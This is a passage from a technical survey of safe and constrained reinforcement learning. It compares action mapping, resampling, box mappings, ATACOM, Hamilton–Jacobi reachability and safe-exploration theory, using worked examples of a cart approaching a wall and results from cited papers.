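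The second task was to fly an aircraft at constant speed to a series of targets. The aircraft can't stop, so no simple replacement exists, and the feasibility model looked only about two steps ahead. Action Mapping clearly outperformed projection and had fewer violations, but some remained, so safety was only statistical. When the feasibility model checked only four points along each planned curve, Action Mapping did little better than SAC without it, while checking 32 points gave nearly all the benefit. *Continuous World Coverage Path Planning for Fixed-Wing UAVs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies the method to drones, also warns that a learned mapping with an approximate feasibility model can't guarantee constraint satisfaction.

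The mapping adds little to the time needed to choose an action. On the arm task, Action Mapping took 1.45 ms per action, compared with 0.87 ms for PPO alone and 6.70 ms for the fastest version with projection. Action Mapping took 16.8 hours to train, including 5.5 for the mapping, compared with 23.5 hours with projection. The projection used a gradient search on the feasibility model rather than a QP. This search can get stuck before it finds a feasible action, so these results don't show how Action Mapping compares with a good QP solver.

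### Drawing again until an action is feasible

Resampling needs no mapping. In *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs*, Hung, Sun and Hsieh (2025) draw an action from an ordinary policy, execute it if it is feasible, and otherwise draw again. The accepted actions follow the same truncated distribution as in the distributional mask. The feasible set can have any shape, because the method only has to check whether each drawn action is feasible.

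Early in training, however, a policy may produce almost no feasible actions. The method, ARAM, therefore trains the policy on an augmented decision problem in which an infeasible action leaves the state unchanged and incurs a penalty K. The machine never executes such an action, but the program records the proposed action, the unchanged state and the penalty. The algorithm learns from these records alongside records of executed actions, which moves the policy towards feasible actions. Because rejected draws are part of the augmented problem, the algorithm can use the policy's ordinary probabilities and doesn't need the normalising constant Z that complicates the distributional mask.

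Hung and colleagues prove that, if rewards are never negative, the best feasible policy in the original problem is also optimal in the augmented one. For example, if K is 0.1, the penalty weight is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, proposing infeasible actions forever has a value of −0.1 × 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = −1. A feasible action has a value of at least −0.99, even if it earns nothing and the agent proposes infeasible actions forever afterwards. If every feasible action instead had a reward more negative than the penalty, the agent could do better by proposing infeasible actions and staying put.

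A small penalty may not raise the acceptance rate enough, and a large one can make the agent too cautious. ARAM learns policies for a range of penalty weights at once, which avoids choosing a single weight during training. In tests on the half-cheetah and a four-legged robot, versions trained with one fixed weight did not achieve both high returns and a high share of feasible actions.

The next table gives the percentage of feasible actions among draws from the trained policies, followed by the time for a million evaluation steps.

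| Task | SAC with projection | Frank–Wolfe method | FlowPG | ARAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm | 93%, 303 s | 97%, 67 s | 95%, 71 s | 98%, 45 s |
| Half-cheetah | 78%, 254 s | 97%, 180 s | 78%, 211 s | 78%, 57 s |
| Hopper | 40%, 175 s | 99%, 89 s | 98%, 103 s | 99%, 62 s |
| Hopper at a set speed | 60%, 97 s | 94%, 83 s | 71%, 91 s | 80%, 64 s |

ARAM was the fastest on all four tasks. It also learned faster and reached higher returns than the other methods across a wider set of eight tasks, which included routing network traffic and distributing shared bikes. The paper's claim of better constraint satisfaction is less convincing, because the Frank–Wolfe method had a higher share of feasible actions on four of the eight tasks and ARAM on three, with one tie. ARAM's lowest share was 72%, on the bike-sharing task with three stations.

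If none of the drawn actions is feasible, ARAM solves a QP to project the policy's output onto the feasible set. It mostly needed between 100 and 100,000 times fewer QPs than the other methods. This is plausible even with a 72% acceptance rate, since ten draws in a row would all fail only about three times in a million. But that rate is an average over states, and in a state where only one draw in 1,000 is feasible, all ten would fail 99% of the time. ARAM is therefore exact for the constraints it can test, but only because it tests the draws and solves a QP when they fail.

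Stolz and colleagues object that resampling has no limit on its computing time, which is why their own sampler eventually switches to hit-and-run. *CS-Pi* (2026) combines resampling with projection for robot policies that turn random noise into an action in several steps. It projects an unsafe action, adds noise to the result and runs the policy again from there, repeating this until the action is both safe and one the policy would plausibly produce. On a shelf task with obstacles added after training, a seven-joint arm finished without a collision in 81% of attempts, compared with 55% for projection alone.

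### Moving unsafe boxes onto safe ones

Dividing the action range into boxes also avoids both the errors of a learned mapping and the repeated draws of resampling. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, check each box as a whole for safety. Their method leaves actions in safe boxes unchanged and shifts each unsafe box into the nearest safe one, rescaling it if necessary to fit.

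For the cart at 9.95 m, four boxes, each 0.5 m/s wide, cover the range of speeds. Only the box from 0.5 to 1 m/s is unsafe, and the mapping moves it onto the box from 0 to 0.5 m/s. A request for 0.8 m/s becomes 0.3 m/s, and one for 0.9 m/s becomes 0.4 m/s, so different unsafe requests still lead to different speeds. Requests for 0.3 and 0.8 m/s both lead to a speed of 0.3 m/s, so the probability density at that speed is the sum of the policy's densities at the two requests. If the mapping rescales a box, that box's term in the sum also includes a scaling factor. A learning algorithm can therefore use exact probabilities, which projection doesn't provide because it maps many requests to a single action.

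The mapping is invertible within each box but jumps between boxes. A request for 0.49 m/s stays the same, while one for 0.51 m/s becomes 0.01 m/s. Geiger and Straehle acknowledge that such jumps may complicate training, but the jumps also let the mapping reach separate safe regions without producing anything in between. A bigger problem is that, as with any grid, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of action components.

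Safety is exact if the check of each box is correct. Geiger and Straehle count an action as safe only if an emergency manoeuvre can follow it without a collision, whatever the other vehicles do within their assumed limits. If no box passes the check, the car carries out the last emergency manoeuvre found to be safe, so the method also relies on a backup policy.

They tested it on imitation learning, where a program learns to drive like recorded human drivers, using about 1,500 car trajectories from a motorway. Cars using their method caused no collisions and never left the road, while the same learner without the safety layer did one or the other in 11% to 13% of runs. But the cars with the safety layer ended up 26% to 32% further from the human drivers' paths on average. The other cars followed their recorded paths, and the test left out cars behind the learner and starting positions that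 were already unsafe.

Adding the layer only after training was just as safe. Geiger and Straehle prove that doing so can make the imitation error grow with the square of the run's length rather than linearly, because the layer can force the car into situations it never learned to leave. In the experiment, the difference was small.

### Feasible now, unsafe later

Most of the MuJoCo constraints limit only what the motors do at the current step. The accelerating cart could keep its acceleration between −4 and 4 m/s² at every step and still drive into the wall. Satisfying such constraints may protect the motors, but it is little evidence that the system will avoid collisions.

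Some limits of this kind don't need a learned mapping. *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing* (Liao, Yu and Yang, 2026) limits how much each joint's command can change per step. If the last command was 0.9, the maximum is 1 and the largest allowed change is 0.2, its formula scales any requested increase to less than 0.1 and any requested decrease to less than 0.2. The limits hold exactly for any policy, and the method got higher returns than correcting actions with a quadratic program (QP) on all four MuJoCo robots tested.

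Brahmanage and colleagues also tried CV-Flows on constraints that apply to the next state, using the ball and spaceship tasks of Dalal and colleagues. They trained the flow on violations predicted by the same kind of linear model. The one-dimensional ball task had no violations, but the spaceship broke a constraint in 12% of training episodes in a corridor and 11% in an open arena. SAC with projection did worse, at 24% and 14%. These violations happened despite the final projection, which can only enforce the predicted constraint. Dalal and colleagues had avoided violations on the same tasks by moving the limits inwards. The formula for CV-Flows has no such margin, which may explain part of the difference.

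An exact mapping has the same limitation. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping*, Richter, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) let an agent choose where a table tennis robot's next movement should end. An invertible mapping turns this choice into a target the arm can reach within its limits, and an optimiser plans the movement. The mapping guarantees only that a plan exists now, so they also require each plan to end in a control invariant set to guarantee that one will exist at every later step. For the accelerating cart, each plan could end with the cart stopped before the wall.

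## Where does the set of safe actions come from?

For the cart, a formula for the stopping distance determines which actions are safe. Most machines have no such formula, but ATACOM, masks and learned mappings all need something equivalent. These methods make it easier to choose an action once the set of safe actions is known, but they shift much of the work to computing that set, as the training times for masking showed.

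Krasowski and colleagues describe two ways to determine which actions are safe. A program can compute a control invariant set before the agent starts, and then accept any action that keeps the system inside that set. Or it can predict at every step where an action might lead, and accept the action if the prediction ends in a safe state.

### Working backwards from failure

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is the classic way to compute the set in advance. It treats control as a game between a controller that tries to keep the system safe and a disturbance, such as wind, that tries to make it fail. Each state has a safety margin, which for the cart is 10 − x. The program computes a value V(s), the smallest margin the system will ever have if both sides play as well as they can. It starts with V equal to the margin and repeats the update

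V(s) ← min(margin(s), max over actions of the min over disturbances of V(next state)).

Each round of updates extends the lookahead by one step. For example, suppose the accelerating cart is at 9.5 m and moving at 2.2 m/s, with steps of 0.1 s and no disturbance. Under full braking it reaches 9.98 m after three steps, so the value of its starting state is still positive after three rounds. It reaches 10.06 m after four steps, so the fourth round makes that value negative. Once further rounds no longer change V, the states where V is at least zero form a control invariant set. If the updates stop before then, the set still includes states that are safe only for a limited time.

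The states outside this set make up the backward reachable tube, from which the worst disturbance can force a failure whatever the controller does. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, explain that robots have usually looked up their current state in a stored tube that took minutes or hours to compute beforehand. If the wind or the obstacles then change, the stored tube is no longer accurate. Their program for graphics processors is fast enough to recompute some tubes while the robot moves.

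### Looking ahead to a safe stopping place

The online method computes a reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in after a given action and a planned continuation. It checks that all these states satisfy the constraints and that the final states lie in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the system indefinitely. For the accelerating cart, the simplest terminal set contains the states in which the cart is standing still in front of the wall.

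The terminal set is essential. Without it, a program that planned only 0.3 s ahead and checked only for hitting the wall would accept full braking at 9.5 m and 2.2 m/s, even though the cart would unavoidably crash soon afterwards. With the terminal set, the program would reject this plan because the cart is still moving at the end.

A short prediction can also reject safe actions. At 9.22 m and 2.4 m/s, the cart can stop in time, but stopping takes 0.6 s, so a program that predicts only 0.3 s ahead finds no plan that ends at a standstill. The designer can lengthen the prediction, which takes more computation, or enlarge the terminal set. If the terminal set contains every state with x + v²/8 ≤ 10, predicting one step ahead is enough, but this requires computing the invariant set beforehand.

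The two methods are therefore closely related. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) points out that the states from which a robust predictive controller can find a plan form an invariant set, provided that its terminal set is invariant. The controller doesn't need an explicit description of this larger set, because searching for a plan tests whether the current state belongs to it.

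Other moving objects make terminal sets harder to find. A stopped car on a motorway is not safe if a lorry is approaching from behind. Krasowski and colleagues say that designers often settle for a weaker requirement, such as legal safety, which does not count collisions that other road users make unavoidable. For predictive filters with moving obstacles, the terminal set may have to change over time, and they know of no straightforward way to change it that still guarantees a safe action at every step.

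### Leaving room for model error

Both methods use a model to predict the effects of actions, so a wrong model can produce a wrong safe set. The usual remedy is to add a bounded disturbance to the model, large enough to cover every difference from the real machine. Krasowski and colleagues call such a model conformant. It can be much simpler than the machine, because the disturbance can also account for details the model leaves out.

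Suppose the velocity-controlled cart may move up to 0.1 m/s faster or slower than commanded. At 9.95 m, a command of 0.4 m/s takes it to 9.99 m after 0.1 s, give or take 1 cm. The far end of this range is at the wall, so the highest safe command is 0.4 m/s instead of 0.5. Krasowski and colleagues use the same kind of check in more dimensions for their quadrotor. They add the predicted region's reach towards each limit to the region's centre, and compare the result with the limit.

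Disturbances can also rule out whole states. If a disturbance can push the accelerating cart towards the wall at up to 1 m/s², the designer can count on only 3 m/s² of braking, and the condition becomes x + v²/6 ≤ 10. At 9.5 m and 1.8 m/s, the cart was safe without the disturbance, but now it might need 0.54 m to stop and has only 0.5 m.

Engineers can check a disturbance bound against recordings of the machine, but this confirms only that the bound held during those recordings. The program also needs an estimate of the current state that is accurate to within a known error.

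### The cost of more dimensions

A Hamilton–Jacobi program usually stores V on a grid, so the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as it does in Berkenkamp and colleagues' method. On one workstation graphics processor, Weekly and Bayen solved a four-dimensional pursuit problem with 31 cells per dimension, about 920,000 cells, in 16 ms. With 51 cells per dimension it took 0.22 s, which is too slow for a robot that needs an answer 30 times a second. Weekly and Bayen recommend other methods above four dimensions and say that their speed-up changes only the constant factors in the running time.

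Restricting the shape of the set avoids the grid. For linear systems, *Projection-free computation of robust controllable sets with constrained zonotopes* (Vinod, Weiss and Di Cairano, 2024) computed a set of states from which a 100-dimensional system can be controlled safely for 20 steps despite disturbances. This took less than 15 seconds on an ordinary computer. The set is an inner approximation, so it may omit safe states but includes no unsafe ones.

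For nonlinear systems, Krasowski and colleagues report that the computation needed to predict reachable sets grows only polynomially with the dimension for most set shapes. However, these shapes cannot represent every safe set, for example one with a hole around an obstacle. Converting sets from one form to another can also be a bottleneck. Krasowski and colleagues could compute invariant sets for high-dimensional systems as zonotopes, but their safety check needed the sets as lists of inequalities, and this conversion required too much computation.

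Neural networks can handle larger systems, but without the guarantee. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, train a network to approximate V, working backwards in time from the end of the prediction. For the systems they study, the best safety action is usually at an extreme, as full braking is for the cart, so they find it by comparing the value of the next state under the highest and lowest setting of each control. They tested the method on problems with up to 80 state variables and used it to keep a physical remote-controlled car from colliding. Their training penalises mistaking an unsafe state for a safe one more heavily than the opposite mistake, but it cannot rule either out, so even an exact mask built on such a network could allow unsafe actions.

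### Is there still a backup policy in disguise?

One could object that all these methods still contain a backup policy. If a method offers at least one safe action in every state the system can reach, then picking one in each state by any fixed rule, such as taking the smallest, gives a policy that keeps the system safe indefinitely and could take over from the agent at any time. Conversely, if no safe continuation exists, no mask or mapping can create one.

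This applies to ATACOM too. If the assumptions of its safety theorem hold, every policy is safe when its actions pass through ATACOM's mapping. A policy that always outputs zero would then be safe, and could serve as a backup or as a safe initial policy.

The objection is right about what the designer must know. To write the accelerating cart's constraint, the designer must already have worked out the emergency manoeuvre, which is to bring the cart to a full stop. Krasowski and colleagues obtained an invariant set for their quadrotor with a method that also produced a safe controller, which they used as a failsafe in some experiments.

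But the system may never have to execute the manoeuvre. Near the wall, a mask or mapping can let the agent choose from a range of gentler actions for the cart, and the agent learns from the one it chose. Sometimes the designer doesn't have to construct the manoeuvre either. A velocity-controlled arm can always stand still, so its designer needs only the constraints and a model. A Hamilton–Jacobi program computes the safest action in each state, so nobody has to think of braking or swerving first.

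An explicit backup is still useful when the computation fails. A predictive filter that finds no new plan can continue with the plan from the previous step, which ends in the terminal set. ATACOM stores no such plan and has only its least-squares compromise.

### A speed limit that the brakes cannot follow

Finding constraints that a machine can satisfy is hard. For the accelerating cart, ATACOM's conversion gave a speed limit of 2d, where d is the distance to the wall in metres. As the cart approaches the wall at speed v, this limit falls at a rate of 2v, so a cart travelling at the limit has to brake at 2v = 4d. The brakes can provide at most 4 m/s², so the cart can follow the limit only within 1 m of the wall.

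The table compares this limit with the highest speed from which the cart can stop in time, √(8d), and with a more cautious limit of 0.63d.

| Distance d | Speed limit 2d | Braking needed to follow it | Highest speed that allows a stop | Speed limit 0.63d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 2 m/s² | 2.0 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| 1 m | 2.0 m/s | 4 m/s² | 2.8 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| 2 m | 4.0 m/s | 8 m/s² | 4.0 m/s | 1.3 m/s |
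| 3 m | 6.0 m/s | 12 m/s² | 4.9 m/s | 1.9 m/s |
| 10 m | 20.0 m/s | 40 m/s² | 8.9 m/s | 6.3 m/s |

A cart at the limit between 1 and 2 m from the wall will exceed the limit but can still stop in time. A cart at the limit 3 m away hits the wall at about 3.5 m/s, even if it brakes fully from the start. So the limit is too loose far from the wall and stricter than necessary close to it.

The 0.63d limit never requires the cart to brake at more than 4 m/s² within 10 m of the wall, but it makes the cart move very slowly over the last metre. Adding a general speed limit of 2 m/s would also keep the required braking within what the brakes can deliver, because the cart would then only have to slow down within the last metre. But at 2 m/s and 1 m from the wall, the cart would be at two limits with only one control, which violates the rank condition of ATACOM's theorem.

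The cart has its stopping-distance constraint, but Liu and colleagues had to design constraints for a simulated quadrotor by hand. One limits the height plus a multiple of the vertical speed, and the others limit the tilt according to the distance from the side walls. They call it an open problem to construct constraints that account for the motors' limits.

The limits also need some margin because the tool moves between controller updates. For air hockey, Liu and colleagues updated the controller 50 times a second, so a tool moving at 1 m/s would travel 2 cm between updates.

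### When ATACOM's assumptions fail

Liu and colleagues tested two of these problems. In the first test, a velocity-controlled robot had to reach a target in a plane with 2, 6 or 10 moving obstacles. The obstacles' top speed was 50%, 100% or 150% of the robot's. A simple controller, with no learning, commanded the robot to move straight towards the target, and ATACOM modified those commands.

Ten obstacles moved in circles. The robot either knew their velocities exactly, estimated them from noisy positions, or treated the obstacles as stationary at each step. The table shows the share of 1,000 runs in which the robot reached the target in time without a collision.

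| Obstacles' top speed | Exact velocities | Estimated velocities | Motion ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the robot's | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 150% | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

Ignoring the obstacles' motion did the most harm, even when they were slow. Estimating their velocities helped a great deal, but when the obstacles were fast it worked much less well than using the exact velocities.

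The failures with exact velocities are more fundamental. If an obstacle comes straight at the robot at 1.5 times the robot's top speed, the gap shrinks even if the robot retreats at full speed. Once the robot is at the minimum distance, no command satisfies the constraint. Stepping aside earlier would have helped, but the constraint depends only on the current distance. Liu and colleagues attribute the collisions at equal speeds to several obstacles closing in at once and leaving no safe action. They recommend better constraints, for example from reachability analysis. When the obstacles moved at random, success with exact velocities was higher, at 1.00, 0.98 and 0.96. Some failures may not be collisions, since a robot trapped between obstacles can also run out of time.

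In the second test, Liu and colleagues gave ATACOM a wrong model of a simulated KUKA arm playing air hockey. The model's maximum joint speeds ranged from 50% to 150% of the true ones. They trained five policies with SAC for 3 million steps for each setting. With the correct speeds, 0.1% of episodes contained a violation. They attribute these violations mainly to the 50 Hz update rate and to errors in following the commanded speeds.

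Models that overestimated the arm's speed generally led to more violations than those that underestimated it. When the arm is slower than its model, the low-level controller reduces the command to what the joints can do, so the arm doesn't complete the motion that was supposed to keep it safe. An arm that is faster than its model can carry out every command. Underestimating the speed did make the arm hit the puck more slowly and score less. A designer who is unsure of a machine's limits should therefore use a low estimate and accept some loss of performance.

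### How far can safe exploration enlarge the set?

Data collected inside the safe set can enlarge it, as the data from the cart's first full stop did. Yang and colleagues analyse where this expansion ends, assuming that the constraints are known and the dynamics are deterministic but uncertain.

Their model lists, for each state and action, every next state that might follow. The feasible zone contains the state–action pairs that are safe whichever of these next states occurs. Their algorithm, safe equilibrium exploration, repeats two steps:

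1. It computes the largest feasible zone under the current model, by working backwards from constraint violations much as Hamilton–Jacobi methods do.
2. It collects data throughout this zone and removes next states that the data rule out, both inside the zone and beyond it.

Yang and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant L to rule out next states beyond the zone. If two state–action pairs are a distance D apart, the next states they lead to are at most L × D apart. Suppose one action took the cart to 9.0 m, and a slightly faster, untried action is a distance of 0.2 from it. With L = 2, the faster action takes the cart to 9.4 m at most, so it does not hit the wall. With L = 6, the cart might reach 10.2 m, so the agent cannot try the action. Yang and colleagues prove that the zone could never grow without some assumption of continuity.

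They also prove that the zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less certain. With finitely many states and actions, the process ends at an equilibrium, where the zone is the largest the model allows and the model is as certain as data from the zone can make it. This zone may still be smaller than the one an agent with a perfect model could use.

In simulation, the algorithm had no violations on any of three tasks. On a double integrator, which moves like the accelerating cart, it took eight rounds to find the entire zone available to a perfect model. It found 95.78% of the zone after ten rounds on a unicycle avoiding an obstacle, but only about 52% after 14 rounds on a pendulum. The pendulum result may also reflect a shortcut in the algorithm. Removing every impossible next state is computationally intractable in general, so Yang and colleagues use a faster test that misses some.

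The results depend heavily on prior knowledge. The double integrator's true Lipschitz constant is about 1.73. With an assumed constant of L = 1.9, the algorithm found the whole zone, but with L = 2 it found only about 1%. The agent was also given the exact dynamics in a small region around the origin. Without this information, it found 0.04% of the zone.

Even the faster test scales badly, because its running time grows with the cube of the number of state–action pairs. The pendulum has about 3,000 pairs even on a coarse grid. Yang and colleagues suggest neural networks for larger problems but have not tested them.

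When L is unknown, they recommend starting with a value that is too large and lowering it until the zone becomes useful, without going below the true value. Data from inside the zone cannot show whether the dynamics change more abruptly outside it, so the designer needs another reason to believe the chosen value is high enough.

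## What can be guaranteed when the dangers are unknown?

Suppose an agent has to press one of two buttons that look identical. One is harmless and the other destroys the machine, and a coin toss has decided which is which. The agent's first press destroys the machine with probability one half, whatever rule it uses. So for any rule, there is at least one arrangement of the buttons in which the first press destroys the machine with probability at least one half. A better learning algorithm doesn't help, because it has no data before the first press.

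A guarantee of zero violations therefore always depends on the agent's prior knowledge, for example that one of the buttons is safe or that a light press does only a little harm. Without such knowledge, a designer can at most hope to limit the violations during learning or to have a safe policy at the end.

### Noticing a mistake before it does harm

A machine that moves gradually is easier to keep safe than the buttons, because a controller can sometimes detect a mistake before it becomes a violation. *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (Ray, Nakahira and Kar, 2024) works out how much information this takes. The paper studies control-affine systems, ds/dt = f(s) + G(s)a, whose drift f is completely unknown. The designer supplies a barrier function that is positive in the safe states.

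They prove that no controller can guarantee safety if its only information is the current state, even if it knows G exactly. For example, the velocity-controlled cart could be on a conveyor belt of unknown speed. When the cart is at the wall, the controller has to choose how fast to retreat, and whatever speed it chooses, a faster belt would still carry the cart into the wall.

A short history of states and actions is enough to solve this problem, however short it is. Suppose the last command was 0.3 m/s towards the wall, but the cart moved at 0.5 m/s. The belt must have added 0.2 m/s, so any faster retreat is safe. In general,

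new velocity = measured velocity + G(s)(new action − last action),

and the unknown drift has dropped out of the equation.

The controller can also work without an exact value of G, as long as it is given the direction in which each control pushes the system and a range for how strongly. Suppose the cart's motor delivers between half and twice the commanded speed. To go from 0.5 m/s towards the wall to 0.1 m/s away from it, the cart's velocity has to change by 0.6 m/s. The controller therefore changes its command by 1.2 m/s, from 0.3 to −0.9 m/s, which is enough even if the motor delivers only half the commanded change.

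The method does not change the agent's actions until the barrier function falls to a chosen margin, and then it applies this kind of correction. Ray, Nakahira and Kar prove that a system that starts inside the margin stays there. In a simulated steering task with four state variables, their agent learned about as fast as CPO and, unlike CPO, had no violations during training.

However, the theorem requires controls that can push the state in every direction. The velocity-controlled cart has such controls, but the acceleration-controlled cart does not, because it can change its position only through its speed. The theorem also assumes that measurements are exact and that corrections can be as large as necessary and applied without delay after each measurement.

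### Trying an action briefly

Now suppose the cart's wiring may be reversed, so a command of −1 m/s could move the cart either away from the wall or towards it. This is the problem of the two buttons again. But if the cart is 10 cm from the wall, the controller can try the command for 0.01 s. If the command moves the cart the wrong way, the cart ends up 1 cm closer to the wall, and measuring its velocity reveals the mistake.

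*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a safety filter that needs neither a model of the dynamics nor a backup policy. The designer supplies a control barrier function h, and a Gaussian process learns the dynamics. For each action, the Gaussian process gives a lower and an upper bound on dh/dt, the rate at which h would change. The filter accepts an action only if the lower bound is at least −α(h) + ε/2, where α is the function from the barrier condition and ε is a small margin.

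When data are scarce, there may be no action that passes this test. In that case, the algorithm picks the action with the highest upper bound, applies it for a time Δt, measures the result and updates the model. Algorithms for bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts, use the same optimistic rule.

The method works because of an assumption about h: in every state, some action achieves a rate of at least −α(h) + ε. If the bounds are correct, the chosen action's upper bound is at least this high. Its lower bound is below −α(h) + ε/2, since no action passed the test. The two bounds are therefore more than ε/2 apart, and a measurement brings them closer together. This can happen only a limited number of times, n, before some action passes. The system stays safe if it can't reach the boundary during these n trials, which requires

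Δt < ε / (L_α L_h L_s n).

L_s is the system's top speed, L_h limits how quickly h changes with the state, and L_α limits how quickly α changes with h. Over n trials α(h) then falls by less than ε, and the system must start with α(h) of at least ε. The theorem as printed reverses this inequality, but the paper's explanation and experiments both favour short intervals. The guarantee holds with a chosen probability, and the designer must also know a bound on how complicated the dynamics are.

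Capone and colleagues tested the method in two simulations, taking 100,000 measurements a second. A car with adaptive cruise control explored for about 6 seconds before the filter always found an acceptable action, and a quadrotor explored for about 2. Neither left its safe set. At lower measurement rates some runs failed, although fewer than when the controller explored with random actions. The rate that succeeded is 2,000 times ATACOM's update rate for air hockey, so these tests support the theory more than the method's use on a real robot.

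It is also hard to know whether a barrier function is valid when the machine's dynamics are unknown. The accelerating cart's barrier, for example, depends on the strength of its brakes. Capone and colleagues suggest starting with a small region that is easy to control, or taking the worst case over several candidate barriers.

### Marking dangers after finding them

If the limits are also unknown, an agent without a model can discover them only by crossing them. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, accept this and restrict how often it happens.

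After every step, their agent receives a damage signal d, which is 1 if something went wrong and 0 otherwise. It also keeps a table B(s, a) with an entry for each state and action. All entries start at zero, and after moving from s to s′ the agent updates the table:

B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − d) + max over a′ of B(s′, a′).

The term log(1 − d) is zero unless there was damage, in which case it is minus infinity and permanently marks the action as unsafe. The last term also marks the action if every action in the next state is already marked. The agent marks only actions that can lead to unavoidable damage, so it never rules out a safe one.

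In the earlier example, the accelerating cart at 9.5 m and 2.2 m/s reaches 9.98 m after three steps of full braking and crashes in the fourth. If the agent has five accelerations to choose from, it must crash five times from 9.98 m before all the actions in that state are marked. The marks can start to spread back to 9.5 m only after that. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability gets the same information from a model instead of from crashes.

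Castellano and colleagues define exposure as the number of times the agent tries an unsafe action, whether or not damage follows. Let N be the number of state–action pairs, ρ the smallest non-zero transition probability, and L the largest number of steps before an unsafe action reveals itself. The expected exposure is then at most

(L + 1)(N/ρ) log(N + 1).

The agent eventually stops choosing unsafe actions, and its final set of safe actions is exact rather than probable. Finding this set also takes less data than finding the best policy, because a single damaging event shows that an action is unsafe, while comparing two rewards takes many samples.

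Still, the bound allows a lot of damage. The paper's navigation task, in which a robot had to avoid an obstacle and the walls of a square room, has 28,224 state–action pairs. Even if (L + 1)/ρ had its smallest possible value of 1, the bound would be about 289,000 unsafe tries. Castellano and colleagues admit that it is loose. It is a bound on the total number of samples the agent needs, which the number of unsafe tries can't exceed.

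The bound also assumes that the agent can sample any state and action at will. A simulator allows this, but a real cart cannot be put at 9.5 m and 2.2 m/s on request. In the experiment, the agent learned the table over two million simulated episodes from random starting states. A Q-learning agent that used the finished table then reached its goal in all 100 test runs, compared with 49 for ordinary Q-learning after 50,000 episodes. This shows that knowing the dangers speeds up learning, but the comparison doesn't count the two million episodes spent finding them.

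*Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020), which introduced the method, shows that if any damage counts as a reward of minus infinity, a policy's value is the sum of its ordinary value and its entry in a safety table. The agent can therefore learn the table without any reward, so it can use the same table for several tasks on the same machine.

If the designer tolerates occasional damage, one damaging event is no longer enough to show that an action is unsafe. For one-step problems, the 2021 paper uses a statistical test that rules out an action once there is strong enough evidence that it is unsafe. Suppose the designer wants to rule out actions that cause damage more than 10% of the time, and accepts a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting an action that causes damage at most 5% of the time. The agent may then try each unsafe action about 146 times on average before rejecting it. A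 test that rejects actions sooner would also reject more safe ones.

### Hard constraints at every step

Theorists have studied the same question for problems with too many states to list in a table. They describe each state and action by m features, as in the linear CMDPs of Kitamura and colleagues, but require a constraint to hold at every step instead of on average. The most convenient assumption is that the agent knows one safe action in every state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2023) reports that Amani and co-authors used this assumption in 2021 to keep an agent safe throughout learning, with high probability.

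That assumption fails for the accelerating cart, which has no safe action at 9.5 m and 2.2 m/s. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) allows for such states. The agent starts with a "safe subgraph", a collection of states and actions that it can follow through a whole episode without a violation. This is much like a known safe policy, together with its safety value at each step. The algorithm then works backwards from the end of the episode, allowing at each step only actions whose possible next states all appear safe.

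The agent must also know which next states are possible after each action, though not how likely they are. It might reject the best action forever if it wrongly believed that the action could lead to an unsafe state, and it would sometimes enter an unsafe state that it had overlooked. Shi and colleagues say that the safe subgraph is necessary too, because without it an agent can't avoid unsafe states in its first episode.

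Wei and colleagues don't require this knowledge. They assume only that every state has some safe action, without the agent knowing which one it is, and they accept violations. Their measure of violation adds up only the positive part of the cost at each step. If the cost alternates between +1 and −1 over 100 steps, the plain sum is zero, but this measure gives 50.

To keep the total small, the agent explores boldly at first. It picks the action with the highest value of

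estimated return − Z × max(0, estimated cost),

where Z is a penalty weight. Both estimates are optimistic, so the return is on the high side and the cost on the low side. An untested action therefore usually looks safe, and the agent soon tries it if it also looks rewarding. As data accumulate, the cost estimates of unsafe actions rise above zero. The weight Z rises with every violation and is also at least as large as the number of the current episode, so the agent gives up actions that it knows to be unsafe.

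Over K episodes of H steps each, the total violation is at most of the order of H√(mK) when the cost is linear in the m features. With ten features and ten steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about 3,200 after 10,000 episodes and 32,000 after a million. The average per episode falls from 0.32 to 0.03, but the total keeps growing. Wei and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the order of √(HK), so no algorithm can improve on square-root growth in K in the worst case. This does not contradict the barrier learner's finite exposure, because that bound is for one fixed machine and grows as ρ shrinks. The worst case can include actions whose cost is only slightly above zero, and an agent needs many noisy measurements to identify them.

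The regret bound is of the same order as the one Amani and co-authors obtained with known safe actions. By this measure, knowing the safe actions doesn't make learning faster, but it does prevent the violations. A slowly growing total of violations is acceptable if each one only makes a battery a little too warm, but not if the first one destroys the machine, because the later episodes that would bring the average down never take place.

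### A safe policy from unsafe training

An agent can also violate its constraint during training and still end up with a policy that satisfies it. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) calculates how many episodes this takes in a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, where the expected total cost must be at most d. The algorithm doesn't need a known safe policy, but it does need to know ζ, the difference between d and the safest policy's expected total cost.

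They give bounds for two versions of the problem:

- **Relaxed feasibility.** The returned policy's return is within ε of the best possible, and its cost may exceed the limit by up to ε. This takes about NH³/ε² episodes, where N is again the number of state–action pairs.
- **Strict feasibility.** The return is again within ε of the best, but the cost must not exceed the limit at all. This takes about NH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes.

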